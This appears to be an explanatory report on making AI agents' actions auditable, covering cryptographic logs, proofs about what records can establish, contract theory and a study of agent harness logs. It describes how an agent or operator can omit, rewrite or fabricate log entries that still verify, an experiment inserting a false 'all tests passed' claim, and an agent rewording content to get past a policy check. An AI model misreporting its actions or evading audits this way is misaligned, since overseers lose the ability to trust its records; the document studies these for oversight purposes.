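# Observing AI agents when neither side controls the evidence: independent records, trusted hardware and third-party audit

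## What does it mean to observe an agent when neither side controls the evidence?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages, calling online services or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Firms have begun to let agents deal with other firms. When a deal goes wrong, someone has to establish what the agent did, and often the only record is a log that one side wrote on its own computers. Independent observation of agents aims to produce a record that neither side could have made up, altered or withheld. Most of the ideas come from accounting, the law of evidence and cryptography, and are much older than AI.

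### The cancelled order

In an invented dispute, a buyer's agent has ordered goods worth 12,000 dollars from a seller, whose agent handles incoming orders. The buyer may cancel free of charge until the goods leave the warehouse. The buyer's log contains a cancellation at 14:02, but the seller's log contains a dispatch at 14:10 and no cancellation before it. Each firm can edit its own log, and no third party observed the exchange.

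The ground truth, meaning what actually happened, whatever the records show, could be any of several things. The agent may have sent the cancellation and the seller deleted it. The buyer may have typed in the 14:02 line the next morning. The message may have been lost on the network, in which case both logs are accurate. Or the two firms may use the same word differently, so that the buyer's software records "cancelled" when it sends a request and the seller's records it only on accepting one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count that last case as a failure in its own right, in which a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have a different meaning on each side of a deal. The two logs alone can't establish which of these happened.

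### The parties, and why the operator is a separate suspect

The buying firm is the agent's owner, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and controls the computers it runs on. In the simplest version of the dispute, the buyer is both owner and operator, but firms can also hire agents from a supplier, and then the operator may be a third company with its own interests. The seller is the counterparty. An auditor is whoever examines the records later, and was not there when the agent ran (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Hearsay*).

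The agent has two main parts. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool, and the harness, a program around the model, carries out those requests. The harness usually writes the log as well.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives reasons to treat the agent and its operator as separate suspects, even though they are on the same side of the deal. An agent goes wrong through a bug, or through instructions that an outsider has hidden in the text it reads (a "prompt injection"). The code that misbehaves then also writes the trace, and what it can falsify depends on what its tools can reach. The operator's staff can falsify the log without any bug, because they hold the administrator's password and can rewrite it days later. They may also have a reason to, since the buyer, not the buyer's agent, owes 12,000 dollars if the cancellation fails.

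The difference matters because a remedy for one problem may do nothing about the other. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a design that keeps the log store and the signing key outside the tools the agent can call, which moves trust from the agent to whoever runs the log collector. If the buyer adopts this design, its agent can no longer alter the 14:02 line, but its administrators can, so the seller gains very little. A buyer that hires its agent from a supplier has a similar worry, because a supplier facing a claim over a botched cancellation could edit the log before handing it over.

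### Five things one may want from a record

A log can be reliable in some respects and not in others. Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence, which means that recorded events took place, from completeness, which means that nothing that belongs in the record is missing. The accountancy body ACCA lists both from the international standard ISA 315. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies them to agents and adds integrity and authorisation. In computer security, the question of who acted falls under non-repudiation. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, which applies to US government cloud services, reproduces a control that calls for evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. That wording already fits an agent.

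In the cancelled-order dispute, each of the five can fail while the other four hold:

- Occurrence: the harness wrote the 14:02 line when the model decided to cancel, and the message never left the building.
- Integrity: the cancellation went out at 14:12, the log recorded it correctly, and someone later changed 14:12 to 14:02.
- Completeness: every line in the seller's log is true and untouched, but the cancellation that arrived at 14:03 is not among them.
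- Who acted: a cancellation did arrive from the buyer's account at 14:02, but a former employee who still had the password sent it.
- Authority: the buyer's agent sent the cancellation and both logs contain it, but the buyer had only ever allowed the agent to place orders.

The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record*, written for archivists, defines integrity as being both complete and unaltered, which combines two of the five. Keeping the two separate is more useful with agents, as a worked case by Zhao illustrates.

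A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Three logs, each written by a different system, can help check this claim: the agent's log, the log of a server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through. For one email, all three agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server recorded a person's approval four seconds before the gateway recorded delivery. For another, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in a chat window, but the permission server's log, which is complete for the period, shows that no permission was issued before the email went out. In a third case, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check but lists three emails, while the gateway's log lists four. The checks show that the entries supplied are intact, but the agent's log may be incomplete. The agent may not have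 sent the fourth email, since a person may have used the same account.

Zhao constructed these records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case does not show how often such failures happen. In another state in the case, the permission server's log for one hour has been lost in a storage migration, and no surviving record shows the permission that the firm's policy requires. Zhao declines to call this a violation, because the permission may have been given even though no record of it survives. The same problem applies to "no cancellation before dispatch" in the seller's log, which counts against the buyer only if the seller can show that the log would have contained a cancellation had one arrived.

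Courts draw similar distinctions. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) explains US evidence rules that let a written certificate from a qualified person replace live testimony that an electronic record is authentic. The certificate does not establish that the statements in the record are true, and it may not establish who wrote them. In *United States v. Browne*, a criminal case about Facebook chats, Facebook's records could confirm that messages passed between certain accounts at certain times. The court linked the "Billy Button" account to the defendant through other evidence, including his admission to the police and a phone found at his home.

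### Hash, signature, hash chain and timestamp

Almost every proposal for trustworthy agent logs uses the same four cryptographic tools. Using them requires no mathematics, and each proves something quite narrow.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string under a sound formula. If the seller kept the hash of a document on Monday and the buyer produces a document with that hash on Friday, it is the same document, but the match doesn't show that its contents were ever true.

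A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Only someone with the secret key can sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this content, but not that the signer told the truth or that the key was still held by its rightful owner. Who holds the key matters more than how strong it is. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) addresses the same problem for scientists who report their own results. It requires that the signing key never belong to the author, who could otherwise sign any result. A buyer who signs their own log could likewise sign false entries.

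A hash chain links the entries of a log by putting into each fingerprint the fingerprint before it. If H is the hash formula, the link for entry *n* is

link(*n*) = H(entry *n*, link(*n* − 1)).

Altering entry 5 changes link 5 and every link after it, so anyone who has kept a copy of a later link can detect the edit. But if only the buyer holds the log, the buyer can insert a false 14:02 line the next morning, recompute every link after it and sign the result, and the new chain will pass verification. If the seller had received the buyer's latest link at 14:05, the forgery would fail because the rewritten chain would not match that link. Zhao likewise notes that unless someone else holds a checkpoint of the email log, a successful check cannot rule out that the operator rewrote the whole chain.

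The "14:02" in the buyer's log comes from the buyer's own computer, whose clock the buyer can set to any time. A timestamp that an outside party attaches to the hash of a message shows that the message existed no later than the stated time, provided the outside party is honest. Figuera relies on this difference to stop backdating. If a thief steals a signing key and writes an old date into a record, whether the record counts depends on when a public log received it. An outside stamp of 14:03 on the buyer's cancellation would show that the buyer had composed it before dispatch, but not that the buyer had sent it.

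All four tools protect a record from the moment someone applies them, so an entry that is false at that point gets the same protection as a true one. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a harness a hash chain over its own log and making it leave out or invent material as it ran. The chain still verified. They distinguish three ways a record can go wrong: omission (something left out), rewriting (something changed) and fabrication (something added that never happened). Cryptography can expose all three if they happen after the record is sealed, but not if the writer commits them beforehand.

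### Why agents make an old problem harder

Merchants faced this problem in ancient Mesopotamia. Figuera cites contracts from about 3000 BCE, pressed into clay before named witnesses who each had their own seal, and later Roman notaries and court reporters. In modern auditing, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, likewise ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence that comes only from inside it.

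With agents, most of the people who used to supply such evidence are gone. If two clerks had handled the cancelled order, each could have testified, and a false account would have required one of them to lie. Here the harness that sent the cancellation, or failed to, also wrote the record of it. Speed adds to the problem, as Reid and colleagues warn that agents act faster than people can intervene and that review procedures built for human speed become overloaded. In the dispute, only eight minutes passed between the claimed cancellation and the dispatch. Once the goods are on a lorry, the buyer cannot recall them alone and has to rely on the seller's cooperation, the contract or a court.

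Delegation can also split the evidence between firms. One agent may pass a task to a second, which calls a service at another firm, and each firm logs only its own part. Reid and colleagues call this a "broken attribution chain", in which the records needed to reconstruct events exist but nobody can join them up. Information about an agent's authority can get lost in the same way. In one of their examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend 20,000 dollars, realizes during a negotiation that it meant 10,000, and lowers the limit in its internal system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new figure. Both firms' logs of the deal could be accurate, but the seller could not have seen that the limit had been lowered.

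Such disputes are probably still uncommon. Reid and colleagues found few agents trading with other agents in mid-2026. Pactum's software, for example, negotiates with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Agents are already making purchases, though. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a scheme in Australia that lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made the payment. Such a payment leaves records with several firms, while a cancellation sent directly between two firms may leave none with anyone else.

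### Who else could have been watching

The dispute lacks a second writer, a party that neither the agent nor the operator controls and that keeps its own record of the same actions. Figuera sets a demanding standard for this record. Neither the agent nor the operator should be able to forge it, and it should come from someone who was present and separate from the agent. The owner should be able to check it without help and retrieve it later, even if the agent has stopped working. Whoever stores it should not be able to read it. Figuera found no existing system that met all these requirements, though the survey also introduces Figuera's own protocol.

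The main difficulty is finding a source that is both knowledgeable and independent, as the audit standard prefers. The seller is best placed to know whether a cancellation arrived but stands to gain by denying it, while the parties with no stake in the order mostly saw nothing. Each candidate observer addresses this problem differently, and each requires trust in somebody new.

| Candidate observer | What it could add to the cancelled-order dispute | Whom one must still trust |
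|---|---|---|
| The receiving service | A receipt: a signed statement that the cancellation arrived | The service, which here is the seller, to issue receipts honestly and not withhold them |
| The keeper of a shared log | Proof that an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since | The keeper, or the witnesses who sign the state of the log; and the parties, to submit true entries |
| Trusted hardware, which isolates a program from the machine's owner | A signed statement of which program the buyer's machine loaded | The chip's maker, and the security of the chip against whoever has it in hand |
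| A reporter of outside facts (an "oracle") | A report of when the goods left the warehouse | The person or device that reports |
| An auditor | A comparison of both firms' records with each other and with any third record | The auditor's independence, and the firms' willingness to open their systems |

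## Why can records written by the parties not settle a dispute between them?

In the cancelled-order dispute, the buyer and the seller could each hand over a perfectly preserved log, and a judge might still be unable to decide between them. Zhao proves a version of this for a single log written by the party whose conduct is in question. The proof takes a few lines, and most of the effort goes into stating precisely what someone is trying to check.

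### What makes a claim checkable

No record can confirm or refute "our agent is safe", because nobody has specified what would count as unsafe. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when the people involved have fixed four things before anyone reads the evidence:

- the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
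- the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

The list adapts ISAE 3000, a standard for assurance work under which practitioners check, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Laws on logging can require much less. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but, as Zhao points out, does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

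The claim "The buyer cancelled in time" fails the test as it stands. To fix it, the two firms would have to name the contract's cancellation clause, the order, the logs that count, who writes those logs, and a rule such as "a cancellation takes effect when it reaches the seller's server". That rule would exclude the possibility that the firms disagree because they mean different things by "cancelled", but it would not show whether a message reached the server.

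Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The verdict is "contradicted" when the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the period. The verdict is "supported" when evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the missing record.

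More logging does not always help with an undecidable claim. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which presents the framework that Zhao's work extends, proves that if checking a policy requires information that no relevant log entry contains, no number of entries will decide whether the agent complied. For example, if the seller's system stores cancellations without their arrival times, ten years of its logs cannot show whether one arrived before 14:10.

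### A month of emails

The claim in Zhao's email case that "a person approves every external email" must be made much narrower before it can be audited. The narrower claim is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a grant for each such email, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email leaves, and a grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count. The narrower claim does not cover emails without attachments, and one approval may cover a batch of documents for one recipient.

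The evidence comes from the same three logs as before, all constructed for teaching, and Zhao varies what the auditor has to work with.

| Evidence | Finding on the email | Verdict on the claim about March |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | None | Undecidable: settings show what the agent could do, not what it did |
| All three logs agree, and a person approved the grant before delivery | Met the policy | Undecidable until the auditor has matched every other delivery too |
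| A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window, and no grant in a complete server log | Broke the policy | Contradicted |
| No grant in any surviving record, and the server log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | Undecidable on this evidence; the lost log is a separate failure of record-keeping |
| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth | Undecidable on this evidence, until another record shows who sent the fourth |

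The click on "confirm" shows that the chat window registered an approval under someone's account. P-7 requires a grant, so the click does not satisfy it, although the person may well have wanted the email to go out. The verdict is about compliance with the policy and does not determine intent or legal responsibility.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao calls a decision rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose an agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and its log lists both. Now suppose it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim that every email sent in March had a valid grant is true in the first case and false in the second, but the log is identical in both.

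A rule that reads only the log therefore returns the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there were three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were two, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". By Zhao's lemma, when two possible histories produce the same records and the claim holds in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both.

Zhao's corollary on coverage shows that a longer or more detailed log does not solve the problem. Suppose a sound rule returned "supported" from the agent's log of some history. The claim must then be true in that history. A second history could contain one more email, sent without a grant, that the agent leaves out of its log. The log would be the same, but the claim would be false. By the lemma, the rule must return "undecidable" in both histories, so it cannot return "supported".

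The corollary also applies to rules that use independent records, as long as the extra email would leave those records unchanged. It no longer applies if every outgoing email has to pass through a gateway that the agent's team does not control, because an extra email would then change the gateway's log and the two histories would look different.

A second corollary concerns authorization. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email together with its recipient and attachment. If only the agent's side recorded the approval, the same records could exist even if nobody approved anything, so they again cannot justify a finding of "supported". The same is true if an independent server recorded that a person approved "an email" but not the recipient.

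Zhao's remaining corollary proves that a record's integrity does not guarantee its completeness. An email that the agent's side never logged does not affect any signature, hash chain or outside checkpoint, so every check still passes, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

Refuting the claim is much easier. Zhao proves that one exception is enough. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false in every history that fits the records. A firm that wants others to believe its claims about its agent has to account for every email, while its critics need only one well-documented failure, so the firm needs a second writer more than they do.

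*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions must preserve, relies on Zhao's result and requires such records to state explicitly what they do not establish. The buyer's log would have to include the statement "does not establish that the seller received anything".

### What the model takes for granted

The proofs assume that the audited party may leave out actions but never records an action it did not take. They also assume that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them.

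Assuming that a log contains no invented actions is reasonable in the email case, where the firm has little to gain from inventing emails. The same assumption would settle the cancelled-order dispute in the buyer's favor, because the buyer's log contains a cancellation at 14:02 and the assumption implies that the cancellation happened.

The lemma and the corollaries still hold without this assumption, because they show what nobody can establish, and allowing more kinds of lie only adds to the histories that fit a given log. But the rule that one exception suffices can now give the wrong result. Suppose an employee leaks a document to the press by email from an account shared with the agent, then edits the agent's log to make the agent look responsible. The gateway log confirms the delivery, and the grant log contains no grant. An auditor following the rule would declare the claim about the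 agent's emails contradicted, even though the agent never sent the email.

Errors in independent records can mislead an auditor in both directions. The auditor may find a false claim supported if the gateway fails to log some emails, while an honest firm looks guilty if the authorization server loses grants. If the server lost one grant in a thousand, 10,000 properly approved emails would produce about ten apparent violations, and one is enough for a finding of "contradicted". An auditor who treats a missing grant as a violation therefore needs some evidence that the grant log is complete, which is the original problem again with a different log.

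Whether a log counts as independent also depends on who is relying on it. In Zhao's case, other teams within the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. Their logs may be independent enough for a manager checking on the team that runs the agent, but for a counterparty, all three logs belong to the other side. If the buyer in the cancelled-order dispute produced its own gateway's log, the seller could reasonably object that the buyer pays the people who maintain it.

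Zhao presents the corollaries only as necessary conditions, so a claim that meets them may still not be checkable. Zhao did not test the method, but outlines a test that would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### When both writers have a stake

In the cancelled-order dispute, each firm keeps its own log and has its own reason to lie. Zhao's proofs cover only one interested writer. The argument below uses the same lemma to extend them to two, but this extension is not a published result. The argument assumes that each firm can omit, alter or invent entries in its own log but cannot touch the other's. An entry's value as evidence then depends on whether its writer would have made it even if it were false.

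Suppose first that both logs contain a cancellation at 14:02. Either the cancellation happened or the two firms agreed afterwards to write it in, and the logs alone cannot show which. This hardly matters between the buyer and the seller. The entry costs the seller a 12,000-dollar sale, so the seller had no obvious reason to invent it, and a judge can hold the seller to it as an admission.

An outsider should be more careful than the parties about trusting records that match. If an insurer compensates sellers for cancelled orders, a buyer and seller can both record a false cancellation and share the money, so the insurer learns very little from their matching records. A match is also weak evidence if both firms copied the entry from the same faulty software, because they then have only one record between them.

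In the actual dispute, the buyer's log shows a cancellation and the seller's does not. The logs would be the same whether the seller deleted a real cancellation or the buyer invented one, so by the lemma no sound rule can decide which happened. The judge also cannot infer that somebody lied, because a message lost on the network would leave the same conflict. The judge can safely use only what both firms accept, such as the order, its price and perhaps the dispatch at 14:10.

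Weighing probabilities doesn't help a judge unless one firm is more credible than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five buyers record a cancellation only if they sent one, while the fifth records one regardless. The 14:02 line is then certain to appear if the buyer cancelled and has a probability of 0.2 if not, which favours the buyer by five to one. But if four in five sellers keep honest logs and the fifth always deletes cancellations, the lack of a cancellation in the seller's log favours the seller by five to one. If nothing got lost in transit and the two firms' honesty is unrelated, the judge is back at even odds.

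Courts still have to rule, so they rely on the burden of proof, under which whoever has to prove a point loses if the evidence is balanced. If the buyer must prove the cancellation, the buyer loses, whatever happened at 14:02. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record does not show what happened. Firms can settle this in their contract, for instance by agreeing that a cancellation counts only once the seller acknowledges it, but the seller could then withhold the acknowledgement. Computer scientists study this problem as "fair exchange".

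If neither log records a cancellation, a judge can usually infer that there was none, because the buyer had a strong reason to record one. The inference fails when both sides prefer to have no record. Two pricing agents that exchange messages to keep prices high would each gain by leaving those messages out of their logs, so the absence of messages from both logs is poor evidence that the firms competed.

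### Facts that both sides know and no court can verify

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s as part of the theory of incomplete contracts. They call a fact observable if both parties know it, and verifiable if a court can establish it too. If the cancellation arrived, the buyer and the seller may both know it, but the judge has no way of finding out.

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985) analyses a case much like the cancelled order. A buyer and a seller sign a contract to trade one item at a later date. Before that date, both learn what the item is worth to the buyer and what it will cost the seller to supply. The court learns neither figure and can establish only whether they traded, what the buyer paid, and the content of certain messages between them. These messages carry unforgeable signatures.

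Hart and Moore compare two ways of sending these messages. With ordinary post, no one keeps a record of what was sent, so a recipient can produce a letter in court or deny receiving it. With telegrams, a telegraph company, which they assume is completely honest, keeps a copy of everything.

If the parties use ordinary post, the contract cannot penalise the buyer for failing to send a notice, because the seller would collect the penalty by denying receipt. Unforgeable signatures do not help, because they prove who wrote a notice but not that it was delivered. The parties can set one price for trading and another for not trading, but they then cannot control what happens when circumstances change.

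Suppose the firms agree that the buyer will pay 12,000 dollars for the item, and nothing if they do not trade. If the item is worth 15,000 to the buyer and costs the seller 9,000, they trade at 12,000. If the cost rises to 13,000, the seller will no longer deliver at the old price, so the buyer offers a new contract at 13,000, just enough to cover the cost. If the cost stays at 9,000 but the value falls to 11,000, the price drops to 11,000 and the seller keeps the whole gain. The firms might have preferred to share the gain equally in both cases, at prices of 14,000 and 10,000, but they cannot commit to that with deniable letters.

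Records written by the parties can settle a dispute if they are sent as telegrams, because the telegraph company keeps a record of who sent what. The contract can require each side to send a message about value and cost, with a heavy penalty for sending none, and can tie the price to the two messages so that both sides do best by telling the truth. Hart and Moore show that parties who dislike risk can then share it as well as if the court could see everything. The telegraph company does not have to check whether the stated values and costs are true.

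Even telegrams generally fall short of the ideal contract if each side also makes hidden efforts to raise the item's value or lower its cost. The result also depends on the telegraph company's honesty, much as Zhao's result depends on accurate independent writers.

Another response is to change ownership. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) uses a power plant built next to a coal mine to explain the theory he developed with Sanford Grossman. The contract does not rule out high-ash coal, so the mine can charge a high price to switch to a better grade. If the plant buys the mine, it can order better coal, but the mine's manager then has less reason to look for improvements, since the new owner can take part of the gain. A buyer that owned its supplier would likewise have little to argue about over a cancellation, but this does not help firms whose agents deal with strangers.

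Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed a cleverer solution, which Hart explains with the same coal mine. The manager announces her cost, and the plant may challenge it. Suppose she announces 80 per tonne and the plant claims the true figure is 60. She pays a large fine to a third party and then receives an offer to supply at 70, halfway between the two figures. If her cost is really 60, she gains by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the third party passes the fine to the plant. If her cost is 80, she refuses, and the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. Knowing this, she announces the true cost and the plant accepts it.

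In theory, this mechanism makes an observable fact as good as a verifiable one. Hart notes objections, including possible collusion with the third party. Eighteen years after the mechanism was published, he knew of no contract that used it. He concludes that people are less rational than the theory requires.

The challenge faces a more basic obstacle in the cancelled-order dispute. It works because a manager with a cost of 60 and one with a cost of 80 respond differently to an offer of 70. Whether a message arrived at 14:03 does not change what the seller wants afterwards in this way. A seller who received it would accept and refuse the same offers as one who did not, so no offer can distinguish them unless the seller minds lying for its own sake.

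### How informative a signal must be to deter a breach

Firms that trade repeatedly may not need a court, because a firm that suspects cheating can stop trading. But each firm sees only part of what happened, which game theorists call private monitoring. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) consider firms that have agreed to keep prices high but cannot see whether a rival is secretly offering discounts. A firm with low sales may suspect cheating, but it may just have had a bad month, and its rivals have noticed nothing. They construct arrangements under which the firms voluntarily tell each other what they saw, and prove that cooperation can then last. This is a "folk theorem", a result showing that players who care enough about the future can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including full cooperation.

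Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, observes that players will not want to report something that triggers a punishment if the punishment also hurts them. With three or more players, detecting a cheat may not require everyone to report, and Compte proves a folk theorem. There is no similar result for two players, though an efficient outcome can almost always be approximated. Sugaya (2011) later proved that a folk theorem generally holds even without communication, if each player can receive enough different signals. Two firms with only their own observations may therefore still be able to sustain cooperation if they expect to trade for a long time, but these theorems do not apply to a buyer and a seller who meet only once.

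Comparing two payoffs gives the basic requirement on a signal. Suppose a seller can gain *g* by breaking a promise, for example by shipping goods it knows to be faulty. A signal, such as a quality report, then comes out good or bad, and a bad one costs the seller *L* in fines or lost future business. Let q_breach be the chance of a bad signal after a breach, and q_honest the chance of one after honest conduct, which is above zero because even careful sellers sometimes get bad reports.

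An honest seller expects to lose q_honest × *L*. A seller who cheats expects *g* − q_breach × *L*. Honesty is at least as good when −q_honest × *L* ≥ *g* − q_breach × *L*, which rearranges to

(q_breach − q_honest) × *L* ≥ *g*.

If a seller gains 1,000 dollars by cheating and loses 5,000 from a bad report, the probability of a bad report must be at least 0.2 higher after a breach than after an honest deal to deter cheating. Bad reports after 30% of breaches and 5% of honest deals are enough, because the gap is 0.25. If 15% of honest deals get bad reports instead, the gap shrinks to 0.15 and cheating pays, even though breaches lead to bad reports as often as before. A seller who can hide the breach also narrows the gap, by lowering q_breach.

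Now suppose an interested party writes the report. If the seller writes it, the report is always good, so both probabilities are 0. If the buyer writes it and collects the 5,000, the report is always bad, so both are 1. If the buyer would lose a valuable supplier by complaining, it may never complain, as in Compte's analysis, and both are 0 again. The gap is zero in each case, and raising the fine does not help, because zero times any *L* is still less than *g*. The arrangements in the folk theorems avoid this only because the players set up the rewards so that truthful reporting is in their interest.

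Few real buyers are that cynical. Suppose the fine goes to the buyer, who reports honestly with probability *h* and otherwise complains whatever the seller did. If an honest report is bad after 90% of breaches and 5% of honest deals, the gap between the rates of bad reports after breaches and after honest deals is 0.85 × *h*. At *h* = 0.25 the gap is about 0.21, which just meets the condition for deterring cheating. But an honest seller gets a bad report in 76% of deals and loses about 3,800 dollars per deal on average, so hardly any seller would agree to trade on those terms.

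Sending the fine to a third party removes the buyer's reason to lie. Lang (2023) reviews the same problem in employment, where pay depends on a boss's evaluation of the work and the boss saves money by giving a bad one. Earlier research found that contracts without payments to third parties fail to motivate workers in such settings. Hart and Moore make a similar point about letters: if a third party received the penalty for a missing notice, the seller would gain nothing by denying receipt. They still exclude third parties from their model because such contracts may be hard to implement. One difficulty is that, in the quality-report example, a seller facing a fine of 5,000 could pay the buyer 2,000 to report that the goods were acceptable. Both would be better off, and the third party would receive a false report.

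## What can an outsider learn from the log that an agent's own software writes?

A log that cannot prove a claim may still help an outsider work out what happened. To measure how much it helps, Dai and colleagues gave agents' logs to models and people to read, then compared the same logs with a second set of records that the harness could not alter. All the agents were writing software, so nobody in the study had money at stake.

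### Who writes the logs today

Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen frameworks for running agents, most of them coding tools. They include OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. In all sixteen, only the harness writes the log. Thirteen keep no audit log that survives normal use unchanged. In the other three, the harness only adds entries to the log. One of the three also has a checksum, but the harness computes it.

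A language model examined the frameworks and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company gave the same verdict on fifteen frameworks and a slightly more generous one on the sixteenth. Neither model found a log that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. People re-judged some of the audit's verdicts on other questions, but none of its verdicts on this one. The audit covers only frameworks with public code, which excludes Anthropic's Claude Code.

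Nian and colleagues had already found that existing agent systems almost never protect their logs against changes. Their scale measures how hard it is to change a log afterwards, and runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed ones. Dai and colleagues instead rated logs by who writes them, so a harness that hash-chains its own log gets only one step above the bottom. Fourteen of the sixteen frameworks were at the bottom and two were one step up.

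That low rating fits their hash-chain test. The chain verified in all 28 runs, even though the harness had left out the model's reply in 14 of them and, in the other 14, had added a claim that the agent had rerun every test and that all had passed.

Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a research harness for fixing software bugs, accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several calls in one reply, or included a setting that SWE-agent does not accept, the harness refused the reply and asked again. It saved neither the reply nor the refusal. The logs lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent. The gaps affected 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those logs showed that calls were missing.

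SWE-agent had refused to run nearly all of the calls missing from its logs, so the logs mostly omitted attempts, not completed actions. Attempts can still matter in a dispute. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the content and gets a person to approve the second version. An auditor who sees only the second email cannot tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs were misleading, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

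### How well models and people read a log

For the reading test, agents on five harnesses attempted fourteen programming tasks, with at most seven minutes for each. Eight tasks re-created faults from real incidents, such as a "dry run" that should have changed nothing but wrote to the data. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and GPT-5.5 in 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

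Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the logs to work out what steps the agent took, what fault it was dealing with, whether it fixed the fault, and whether anyone had altered the log. Thirty-three people did parts of the same work.

The models had to quote evidence for each answer, and a program traced each quotation to its source. A quotation counted as corroborated if it appeared in the material and was not in the agent's own words. In one log, for example, a tool's output reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote "All checks pass"; only the tool's output would count. This standard is generous because the harness records the tool output and could falsify it. The only evidence the experimenters supplied themselves was the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end.

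With the harness's log, Claude named the fault in 91% of the first 140 runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17%. Claude often found the fault without the log too. It reached 64% with just the experimenters' two pieces of evidence, and 86% when they added an outside recording of the run, which included what the harness printed on the screen.

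The models were much worse at judging how well supported their answers were. Claude rated 87% of its quotations as corroborated, when the true figure under the generous standard was 69%. Gemini's rating was 96% when the true figure was 41%, and DeepSeek's was 94% when the true figure was 48%. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence in those runs by at least 10 percentage points, and the gap was 30.

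Five people checked 100 labels from the program that traced the quotations and agreed with 82. In ten of the other 18 cases, they could not find the quotation. In seven of the remaining eight, they judged the evidence weaker than the program had, so human labels would probably make the models look slightly worse. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore not ask the same model which of its findings have independent support.

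### Why the reader that caught most alterations was not the best

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice tampering by making altered copies of 115 logs, each with one entry removed, rewritten or invented. They refined the alterations until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side picked out the altered one only 57.5% of the time, close to chance. Real tampering may be clumsier and easier to spot.

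| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 27 |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 logs, 50 of them altered, Gemini would flag about 43 altered logs and 396 unaltered ones at these rates, so only one in ten of its flags would be correct. Claude would flag about 24 altered logs and 50 unaltered ones, so one in three would be correct.

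The difference between the two rates, which limits how much a fine can deter, is exactly the same for Gemini and Claude. If an operator were fined 5,000 dollars for each flagged log, the fine would deter tampering worth up to about 2,200 dollars with either reader. But an honest operator would lose an average of about 2,100 dollars per log with Gemini as the reader, compared with about 260 dollars with Claude.

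Much of Gemini's high detection rate comes from a general tendency to answer "altered". When the altered entry was short, Gemini flagged 97% of the altered copies but also 83% of the originals. The researchers caused some of these false alarms by replacing repeated text in the logs with markers, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points.

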